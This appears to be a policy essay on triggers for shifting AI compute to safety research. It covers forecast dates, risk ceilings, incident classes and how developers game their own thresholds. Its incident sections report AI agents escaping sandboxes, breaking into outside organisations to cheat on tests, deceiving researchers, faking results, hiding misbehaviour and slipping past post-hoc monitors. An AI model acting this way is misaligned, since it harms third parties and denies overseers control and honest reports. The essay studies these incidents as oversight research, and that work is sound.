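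If AI arrives a year late, the company has done an extra year of safety research. The reduction in hazard is 73 percent if that research is as useful as later work, and 54 percent if none of it applies to the models that follow. Taking 15 percentage points of compute from customers for that year would cost about $6 billion at Anthropic's July–September spending rate. That is a lot to spend on a possible false alarm, but compute spending is growing so fast that the same share costs far less in the year before takeoff than in the year after it begins.

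For a modest shift toward safety, then, setting the date too early is usually better than setting it too late, but a full stop is different. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pausing too early stops development at a point where safety efforts achieve less, and prevents people from learning when the critical period will come. It favors limits that governments can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate.

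A company could try to allow for forecast error when setting its date. In January 2026, it could have started from Kokotajlo's median of late 2029 and subtracted the 17 months of all-out safety research that Gan's scenario requires. Subtracting another 16 months for the error would have given a date in early 2027. That date looked extremely cautious at the time, but it would still be too late if the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in February 2027.

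### Can the company revise the date?

A company can revise its date when the forecast behind it changes, but the revision may come too late. Suppose a company had planned in January 2026 to act one year before Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder. Its original date would have been in late 2028, and the April update would have moved it to mid-2027. By November, an even more demanding milestone was likely in 2027, so the date should probably have passed already. Revising the date would have saved the company from waiting two more years, but it would not have given it the year of preparation it wanted.

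Revising the date also brings back the disputes it was supposed to avoid, because someone has to choose which forecasters to follow and how much their estimates must change before the date does. A company that can always postpone the date has committed itself to very little. In February, a company that had planned around *AI 2027* could have cited the slower progress as a good reason to wait most of a year longer. It would then have had to reverse that decision within months, after reassigning the chips and making promises to customers.

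A compromise would let a company move the date earlier on its own but require an independent body's agreement to move it later. This fits the table, in which acting a year late loses more protection than acting a year early. But it would make companies reluctant to move the date earlier, because by responding to a single alarming forecast they could commit themselves to billions of dollars of spending that they could not easily undo. The independent body would need to be willing to grant a delay when the evidence changed, and it would need the measurements to judge whether it had.

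## Can an estimated level of risk serve as the trigger?

Capability scores, research speedup and dates are all proxies for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and they can be poor ones. If safety research keeps up, a more capable model may be no more dangerous than the last one, but a capability trigger would fire anyway. A company could instead have assessors estimate the risk directly, and give safety research more compute when the estimate gets too high. Lifland and colleagues regard a limit on risk as the ideal form of regulation, and call their other proposals, such as minimum safety shares, "imperfect proxies" for it.

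### One percent a month

A risk ceiling limits how much risk a developer may impose. Lifland and colleagues, for example, suggest requiring each company to keep existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, below 1 percent per month. Third-party assessors would estimate the risk, and the government would enforce the limit.

To convert a monthly hazard into a probability over a longer period, one adds up the months to get a total, H, and then calculates

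probability = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. The limit applies to each company separately, so three companies at the limit would together impose a hazard of 0.03 a month, or a 30 percent chance of catastrophe in a year and 42 percent in 18 months. Such a limit is extremely lax by ordinary standards and looks strict only when compared with the 75 percent that the same group's example gives for an unregulated takeoff.

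The proposal's main attraction is that a company could meet a risk limit however it liked. Lifland and colleagues imagine companies agreeing to switch to AI algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, because this would lower everyone's estimated risk. A company with strong evidence of safety could also keep developing more capable models, whereas a fixed cap on capability research would hold it back despite that evidence.

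The group has doubts about its own proposed risk limit, which would take longer to prepare than the other proposals and might be hard to carry out competently. Auditors would also have to identify which uses of AI count as AI research. Because risk assessment is subjective, the limit would give a malicious or incompetent government more room to do damage. An official could accept a low estimate for a favored company and a high one for its rival, and outsiders would struggle to prove either wrong.

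Assessors have at least started to practice assessing risk. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### What happens at the ceiling

Gan turns a risk ceiling into a rule for allocating compute. A developer works at full speed until the hazard reaches the cap. It then slows capability research just enough to stay at the cap, and moves the freed compute to safety research. In Gan's model of the takeoff period, the permitted pace is

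pace = (c × e^S − h) / k

Here c is the cap, S is safety knowledge, h is the hazard of operating the current model, and k is the hazard of advancing to a stronger one. More safety knowledge lets the developer advance faster without exceeding the cap. If h is greater than c × e^S, the developer exceeds the cap even if it stops all capability research, because it is still running a dangerous model.

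A ceiling keeps the hazard fixed and lets the delay vary, whereas fixed compute shares determine when each capability arrives, and the risk then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. The table compares Gan's ceiling, a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, with fixed shares of 7.7 percent of compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's fitted value | Delay under the ceiling | Minimum chance of catastrophe under the ceiling | Delay under fixed shares |
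|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 45% | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 25 months | 71% | 12 months |
| 0.25 | 52 months | 92% | 12 months |

The delays come from Gan, and the probabilities follow from them. A developer falls behind only while it is at the cap, so it must spend at least as many months there as it loses. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, a developer could obey the ceiling every month and still face at least a 92 percent chance of catastrophe, which is higher than the 75 percent Gan assumes at full speed.

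The ceiling performs badly here because it takes effect late and then keeps a dangerous model in use for years. Gan compared the rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research might work. Fixed shares lowered the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, while the ceiling's effect ranged from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase.

These results are a reason not to wait until the cap binds, but a developer could still use the cap to test its plans in advance. Learn-then-replay, which puts the safety research first, can stay under the same cap with far less total risk. Gan also mentions a budget for total hazard as an alternative. For example, a budget of 0.105 for the whole takeoff period would hold the probability of catastrophe to 10 percent however long development took.

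### How people estimate the risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one for misalignment. It divides the main risk into misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each type, the risk depends on how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would cause, and how much of that harm would get past the company's defenses.

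This structure lets readers see which step to dispute, but the steps are not independent. One of Anthropic's central claims is that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning they couldn't do much harm without leaving evidence. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. The company bases this claim largely on tests, but a model with such capabilities might recognize the tests and behave deceptively during them.

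Expert elicitation means asking knowledgeable people for probabilities, usually with a precise definition of the event and a deadline. It can draw on evidence that nobody knows how to put into a formal argument. But the answers depend on who is on the panel, and most experts have no access to companies' unreleased models.

AI systems can make such forecasts too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The models can forecast hundreds of outcomes and update their forecasts as news comes in. In July, an AI model matched the best human forecasters on the institute's benchmark. This is good evidence of skill on questions with known answers, but nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time to learn from it. A misaligned model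 would also have a reason to understate the risk.

Incident records give the most direct evidence, but there has been no AI catastrophe to count. If an event has not happened in n months, the 95 percent upper limit on its monthly chance is about 3/n by a standard rule. Ruling out a constant hazard of 1 percent a month would therefore take about 300 months, or 25 years, without a catastrophe. Smaller incidents are more common, and the institute's dashboard forecasts their total harm at several levels, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Someone still has to decide how a rise in small incidents changes the chance of a large one.

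No accepted method combines all this evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews five research traditions, draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and sets out an agenda of open questions.

### How far the estimates differ

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, gave one of the most widely reported estimates in September. CBS News reported it in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gave the period as the next 10 years. The table compares it with other estimates. The last column spreads each probability evenly over its period, assuming 30 years for Amodei's "next few decades."

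| Who | Event | Period | Probability | Average hazard per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, median (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 12 months from September 2026 | 0.01% | 0.0008% |
| AI models, median (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | To the end of 2050 | 6% | 0.02% |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | A similar event | By 2050 | 2% | 0.007% |
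| Samotsvety, a forecasting group (cited by Gan) | Takeover by misaligned AI | 2022 to 2100 | 25% | 0.03% |
| Amodei (cited by Forecasting Research Institute) | Human extinction | Next few decades | 25% | about 0.08% |
| Hubinger (Tom's Hardware) | AI kills all humans | Next 10 years | more than 10% | more than 0.09% |
| AI Futures Project (cited by Gan) | Catastrophe, which Gan reads as irreversible loss of control | An 18-month takeoff at full speed | 75% | 7.7% |

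The highest average is more than 9,000 times the lowest, but much of that gap arises because the estimates cover different periods. A takeoff may not begin within the next 12 months, and the forecasters expect the danger to rise as AI improves. When the AI models assumed that capabilities would grow faster than they had predicted, their forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Estimates for the same date differ less. The four AI models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent.

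Even so, only the AI Futures Project's average would exceed a limit of 1 percent per company per month. Hubinger's estimate would be far below it if the danger were spread evenly over ten years, but would reach about 1 percent a month for the whole industry if the danger were concentrated in ten months. A government that chose its assessors from the expert panel could therefore have a trigger that never fired, while one that chose them from the AI Futures Project would expect it to fire during takeoff. The choice of assessors may matter more than whether the limit is 1 or 2 percent.

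Statements in words are even harder to compare. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a September 2026 interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans. In So8res's account, the closest Amodei came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high." He may have lowered his earlier estimate of 25 percent, or he may think that 25 percent is not all that high.

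### What nuclear regulators have

Nuclear regulators have used numerical risk goals for decades. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. It set a similar goal for cancer deaths. The agency also uses a benchmark of about one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core will suffer serious damage.

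The AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent a month is about 1,200 times that frequency, and the outcome is far worse. Most core damage accidents would kill few people or none, because a containment building surrounds the reactor.

Engineers estimate the frequency of core damage at a nuclear plant by tracing sequences of failures. For example, a storm might cut off outside power, the backup generators might fail to start, and the batteries might run out before anyone restored power. Plants have decades of records on how often generators and pumps fail, so analysts can put a measured frequency on most steps. They also understand the physics of an overheating core, and a plant's design stays much the same for years.

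They can also check the results against history. Reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and cores have melted at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl and in three reactors at Fukushima. Counting only those five gives a rate of about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, which is 2.5 times the American benchmark. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled the backup power for several reactors, the kind of shared cause that analysts easily underestimate.

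Aviation has even more data, since airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year. Regulators ask manufacturers to show that any failure likely to destroy an airliner has a chance of around one in a billion per flight hour.

AI developers have no comparable record. They replace their models every few months, can't test the parts of a model separately as an engineer tests a pump, and don't know all the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Unlike a pump, a model may also behave differently when it is being observed.

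### How an error becomes a delay

Errors in a risk estimate translate directly into lost time. Suppose the hazard doubles every three months and the assessors' estimate is four times too low. When the true hazard reaches 1 percent a month, they report 0.25 percent. Their figure needs two more doublings to reach the limit, so the trigger fires six months late, when the true hazard is 4 percent. In general,

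delay = doubling time × log₂(size of the error)

If the risk estimate is eight times too low, the trigger fires nine months late. A safety case that multiplies three factors can easily be wrong by that much, because each factor only has to be estimated at half its true value.

In Gan's scenario, the hazard grows faster as takeoff proceeds. With development at full speed, a correct estimate reaches the ceiling in month 13.1, which leaves 4.9 months before takeoff ends. Under Gan's parameters, an estimate four times too low would reach the ceiling in month 16.2, leaving 1.8 months, and one 25 times too low would not reach it before takeoff ended. An estimate four times too high would trigger the shift in month 7.0, leaving 11 months, so overestimating the hazard is much less dangerous than underestimating it by the same factor.

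A company could allow for such errors by setting the trigger at a lower level of risk. To start safety research at the beginning of Gan's takeoff period, when the hazard is 0.47 percent a month, it would have to set the trigger at about a tenth of the ceiling, or roughly 0.16 percent a month for each of three companies. Assessors would then need to distinguish 0.16 percent from 0.02 percent, which present methods can't do.

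### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic's risk reports mostly avoid numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) described the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible." According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" between its first and second reports of 2026. It also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier, during which its estimate had been too low without anyone noticing.

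Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's individual claims about misalignment implied a very low risk, but the company rated the risk "low" because it was uncertain about those claims. That seems sensible, but the rating can then rise either because the danger grew or because the company trusts its evidence less. Both are decent reasons to do more safety research, but a regulator can't tell from either whether the risk is above or below 1 percent a month.

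A company could tie its trigger to the wording of a risk rating. If Anthropic had promised to move 5 percent of its compute to safety whenever its misalignment rating rose, it would have had to act in August. But the report assesses only the models Anthropic had on July 15, so the rating alone provides no lead time. Anthropic's "low" is compatible with Hubinger's 10 percent because Hubinger was looking ten years ahead.

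METR has reviewed these ratings several times. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low in February, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had only the report's evidence, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but changed none of its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,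 summed up METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

An outside review that works only from the company's own report can find bad reasoning but not evidence the company left out or never collected. METR published its review on October 20, 97 days after the date the ratings describe. If hazard doubles every three months, it had already doubled by then.

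In its November review of the section on automated research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's threshold for research acceleration. A trigger based on acceleration might therefore have fired in July, while one that required more than a "low" risk would not have fired on the same evidence.

### A limit or a piece of evidence

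Supporters of a numerical limit can reply that every other trigger also depends on a risk estimate, but leaves it unstated. A company that picks a capability score of 205 or a twofold speedup as its trigger has judged how dangerous AI will be at that point. If it stated that judgment as a probability, other people could challenge it and compare it with other estimates. A risk limit also rewards a company for making its models safer, which a capability threshold does not. It also covers dangers that nobody has written a test for, as long as the assessors think of them.

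The case for using risk estimates only to inform judgment draws on the regulation of nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls its approach "risk-informed," meaning that it considers the calculated risk together with safety margins, backup systems and engineering judgment. If regulators with thousands of reactor-years of data don't rely on a calculation alone, it would be strange to do so for AI. A hard limit also makes too much depend on a single number. A company might carry on at 0.9 percent and lose billions of dollars at 1.1 percent, although no assessor can tell those two apart, or tell either from 0.1 percent.

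With present methods, the second case is stronger, but a company could still use changes in the estimates. It could ask the same panel the same question every month and raise the safety share each time the median estimate doubled. A panel whose estimates were always four times too low would still report each doubling on time, so nobody would have to settle whether the true risk was 0.1 percent or 1 percent. This would fail if the panel's bias changed, for example because new members joined or a company stopped sharing evidence, or if the danger grew faster than the panel revised its estimates.

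## Can warning incidents serve as the trigger?

A warning incident is an event in which an AI system does something harmful, or shows that it would, in a way that suggests something worse is possible. A company could promise to give safety research more compute after any incident above a set severity. Nobody would have to forecast the incident, because it would already have happened, whereas forecasters can argue for months about whether a risk is 0.1 percent or 1 percent.

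Some incidents cause harm, as when a model breaks into another company's systems. In a near miss, a model attempts something harmful but does no damage. A model can also misbehave in its developer's tests, where nobody outside is at risk. Definitions differ on which of these count as incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines incidents as events that directly or indirectly cause harm, while Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also include events that could have caused harm. A trigger that used the first definition would ignore near misses.

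Incidents also differ from capability tests in showing that a model will sometimes break into a company, not just that it is able to.

Incidents also move people who would not respond to an index. OpenAI called its July incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three state lawmakers used the same phrase when they asked AI companies for a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). IAPP reported that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident. A senator would be unlikely to do that over a 5-point rise in a company's ECI score.

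### The 2026 record

The July incident began when OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It ran the tests without the safeguards it puts on the models its customers use. AI agents that were supposed to work alone, without internet access, found ways to communicate and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to cheat on the test.

OpenAI blamed several habits the models had picked up, including cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible and adopting goals from other agents. It also blamed its own failure to monitor these tests. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

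OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

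The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in its own tests, which deliberately gave models internet access. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project, but knew of no real-world harm. Two of the 19 involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had accidentally set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more transgressive methods.

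Meta had also reported that a model escaped a test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had bad test results but caused no known outside harm. The company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model reportedly disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

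| Episode | Conduct began | Developer or tester noticed | Disclosure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | July 11 | July 19 | July 21 | Two-week pause in some training; largest run on hold until August 28 |
| Claude models enter three organizations' systems | From April | July 24 | July 30 | Pauses in hacking tests and some training |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | September 9 | Much wider search of old transcripts |
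| AISI's test | By July 28 | July 28 | August 4 | Anthropic asks outside testers to follow new rules |
| GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaves in OpenAI's tests | By September | By September | September 28 | OpenAI cancels the October release |

### Did any of this move research labor?

Apparently no developer has published a figure showing that an incident raised the share of its compute going to safety research. OpenAI came closest when it said it had redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, but it did not give a number or say how much AI labor went with them.

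OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that safety and alignment work would move first into its new, more secure research environments. Safety research may therefore have made up a larger share of the AI research running at OpenAI for a few weeks. But much of that increase would have come from pausing capability research, and OpenAI restarted its largest paused run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

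OpenAI attributed the pause both to the incident and to early evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A trigger based on capability might therefore have produced much the same pause.

The incident did lead OpenAI to spend more compute on monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. If a developer monitored a quarter of all its compute at that rate, monitoring would use another 5 percent of its total, as much as Gan assumes for all safety research. Monitoring may be the right response to an incident, but it mostly catches known kinds of misbehavior. If a trigger requires only "more compute for safety", a developer could therefore comply by spending a lot more compute on monitoring, without doing any new research.

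In April, before it knew of any of these incidents, Anthropic began shifting about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers also moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Anthropic acted because its security team thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. The company says no incident prompted its November delay either.

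Anthropic's July figure for the share of research compute used for safety covers a week that ended the day before OpenAI's disclosure. A comparable figure for August would show whether the incidents changed that share.

### Conduct that nobody sees

An incident trigger works only if someone notices the incident, and the most dangerous models may be the best at avoiding notice. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found little evidence that the agents involved tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders, yet OpenAI did not notice the break-in for eight days.

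Anthropic could reach only two of the first three affected organizations, and they had not detected the intrusion either. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior. But the monitors that review transcripts afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its environment as simulated.

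In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior. If they get better at hiding it, recorded incidents could become rarer while the danger grows, and a company that relied on an incident count might even reduce the share of its research labor that goes to safety.

### What caused it?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had said they were in a simulation, and the company largely took them at their word. It reversed this judgment in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points within the original transcript with edits that made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

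McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, sees the incidents mainly as failures of containment. Anthropic partly agrees, since it believes properly isolating the tests would have prevented them. Poor containment and misalignment can both be real causes, but they call for different responses, because improving isolation is mostly engineering while fixing misalignment needs research.

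A trigger that required proof of misalignment would have fired on September 9, 41 days after Anthropic's first disclosure. A trigger based on conduct could have fired as soon as the company found that a model had entered a real organization's systems without permission. That trigger would also work if the cause remained in dispute.

### Getting used to it

METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A company that shifts compute to safety after the first such incident may see later ones as ordinary software problems.

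Something like this happened at OpenAI before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an unauthorized message board and the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The company opened a security incident, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing. The leaders who responded did not know how significant the earlier communication was, and agents were back on the internet by July 8.

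At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. The company wrote in September that its incidents were more severe than those it had reported before, but did not represent a new kind of misalignment. That may well be correct, but standards slip this way, because each incident looks familiar after the last one. A company can resist this by defining severity in advance instead of comparing each incident with recent ones.

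### A reason not to look

A trigger makes incidents expensive for the company that finds them. At Anthropic's July–September spending rate, moving 5 percent of all compute to safety research would redirect about $500 million a quarter. Anthropic found its incidents through a voluntary search, and it might have searched fewer transcripts, or searched less carefully, if a discovery had required that shift. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR has acknowledged that disclosure rules can encourage developers to avoid discovering risks.

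Aviation handles this problem by separating reporting from punishment. American pilots report near misses to NASA rather than to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees the reports, as TinyFish explains. The regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days, unless they involve an accident or a crime.

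Aviation's near-miss reports help people learn from incidents, but they are a poor measure of how often incidents happen. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report. If every near-miss report cost an AI company hundreds of millions of dollars, the reports would probably stop. Companies therefore need a way to report near misses without automatically having to move compute to safety research.

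Nuclear regulators rely more on mandatory reporting. American plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many less serious events. An international scale ranks nuclear events from 1 to 7, with accidents starting at 4. Chernobyl and Fukushima were both rated 7.

### The duty to report

AI developers have some legal duties to report incidents, but these are new and fairly narrow. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and to notify an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death or injury, but one covers a model that deceives its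 developer to evade controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, so whether it would have to be reported probably depends on how one reads the deception category.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A New York law with a 72-hour deadline is due to take effect in January 2027. None of these rules requires a company to change how it divides its compute.

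The United States also has no federal agency with both the mandate and the expertise to investigate AI incidents, according to two experts quoted by Common Dreams. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. More than 120 organizations have proposed a shared reporting framework, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). TheNote reported that members would record near misses as well as harm, and could not avoid reporting harm by arguing that it was unintended.

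### Writing the trigger in advance

A company could adapt the nuclear scale so that incidents in the higher classes trigger a change in compute. The responses below are invented, and the percentages are shares of all compute.

| Class | What happened | Example from 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model deceives people or exceeds its permissions in a test, with no outside effect | GPT-6.1 Astra | Report it and keep the evidence |
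| 2 | A model acts against real people or organizations without known harm | AISI's test | The same, but treat it as class 3 if the company hid it or reported it late |
| 3 | A model enters an outside system or takes control of the developer's own infrastructure | Hugging Face; Anthropic's four incidents | Move 5 percent of compute from capability to safety research for six months |
| 4 | A model causes deaths or massive damage, or its developer cannot promptly stop it | None of these episodes | Stop capability research until an outside body agrees to a restart |

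Someone other than the developer should assign the class. METR (2026) rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its user's limits and by what it did to avoid detection. An outside panel could use the same criteria and raise an incident by one class if the model tried to conceal it, because concealment makes the next incident harder to find.

The panel would need a short deadline, perhaps 72 hours, and would have to classify the conduct before anyone knew its cause. OpenAI took more than a month to publish its full account, and Anthropic took about as long to change its explanation. If the panel missed the deadline, the higher class would apply until it decided. OpenAI now uses a similar default for its most severe monitoring alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviors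 require escalation and who can stop or restart work, but the published plan covers only containment and does not address the safety share.

Moving compute to safety research could take longer than it appears. An incident may force a company to pause capability research, which frees chips at once. But safety researchers also run AI agents, and after the Hugging Face incident their work needed more secure environments too. A company that wants to act within 30 days of an incident has to build those environments beforehand.

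Employees need legal protection and a way to report directly to the panel, because managers who would lose compute have a reason to keep an incident quiet. The company needs some protection as well. Under the rules in the table, it loses no compute over a class 2 incident that it reports promptly, but does if it hides the incident. The company would still have little reason to search for class 3 incidents, so the rule should also require it to search old transcripts regularly and have outsiders check a sample.

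### From the first warning to the catastrophe

An incident can provide plenty of warning. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on May 26, 46 days before they broke into Hugging Face. If the company had treated this as a serious incident, it could have stopped the tests and probably prevented the break-in. Forty-six days would also have been enough to start moving compute to safety research, though not to get many results.

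How much warning to expect before a catastrophe depends on how much more common minor incidents are. Suppose both kinds occur at random, minor incidents are r times as frequent as catastrophes, and both rates double every d months. The typical gap between the first of each is then about

gap = d × log₂(r)

If rates double every three months and minor incidents are 100 times as common, the gap is about 20 months, slightly more than the 17 months of all-out safety research in Gan's scenario. If they are only ten times as common, the gap is ten months. But r includes only the incidents that people detect, so models that hide minor misbehavior shorten the warning.

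Slow detection leaves even less time to respond. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. If the company took that long to find an incident from the first day of Gan's takeoff period, then immediately moved chips from serving customers to raise safety research from 5 to 20 percent of all compute, the final hazard would fall by 38 percent instead of 54.

The catastrophe may also come without warning. Under the same assumptions, it comes before any minor incident with probability 1/(r + 1), which is about 1 percent if r is 100 and 9 percent if r is ten. If a model behaved well until it could take control, r would be close to zero, and an incident trigger would almost certainly fire too late.

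## How can a developer game, delay or redefine its own trigger?

An AI developer usually runs the tests behind its own trigger, interprets the results and holds most of the evidence. It also bears the cost if the trigger fires. At Anthropic's July–September spending rate, each percentage point of compute moved to safety research takes about $100 million a quarter from other uses, so even an honest company has reason to hope for results that don't fire the trigger.

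### Six ways to avoid acting

Suppose a company has promised to raise safety research from 5 to 20 percent of all compute once its AI progress runs at twice the earlier pace. The pace then roughly doubles. The company could still avoid the shift in at least six ways.

Because safety policies are mostly voluntary, a developer can rewrite its threshold, for example from "twice" to "three times", before it publishes a measurement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. This requirement lets outsiders notice a rewrite but gives them no power to stop it.

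A developer could choose a baseline that makes the measured speedup smaller. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup compares Anthropic's recent progress, about 29 index points a year, with about 15 a year over the previous 19 months. If the baseline ran six months longer, it would include some of the faster progress, and the same data would give a speedup of about 1.6.

A developer could delay its trigger by counting only AI's own contribution to progress, which is about 1.7-fold on METR's figures. This would put it further from a doubling than if it counted all progress.

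A developer could test late, or test only the models it has released. Even a regular timetable leaves gaps. Anthropic plans a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report comes out, the previous one can describe models from seven months earlier, a gap of about 17 index points at the current pace. Anthropic also promises an extra analysis when an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the 30-day deadline starts only when the company determines that the model poses such risks.

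A developer could report a borderline result as below its trigger threshold. METR's 95 percent interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so "less than two" and "about two" would both be defensible summaries of its estimate.

A developer could also keep the evidence private, so that an outsider who suspects it chose a convenient baseline couldn't redo the calculation with a better one. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

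Someone could do all of this in good faith, because first definitions are often poor, longer baselines are less noisy, and detailed results can help competitors. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the drafting of the policy's third version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that declaring a model to have crossed either of two high thresholds could have been extremely damaging, because the old policy would then have required Anthropic to pause or slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls.

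Small concessions to that pressure add up. If the true speedup is 2.2 and three judgment calls each lower the estimate by 10 percent, the company reports 1.6. Each call might be defensible on its own, so outsiders learn more from checking whether a company's choices keep shifting the estimate in the same direction than from asking whether any one of them was dishonest.

### Four versions of one threshold

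Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research three times since May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two such thresholds. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

The higher threshold was a "dramatic acceleration" in effective compute, a measure that treats better methods as if they were extra chips. Anthropic estimated that in an average year between early 2018 and early 2024, training compute grew 4.2-fold, algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient, and improvements after training added another factor of 3. Together these make about 35-fold growth a year. The threshold was two years of such growth in a single year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35²).

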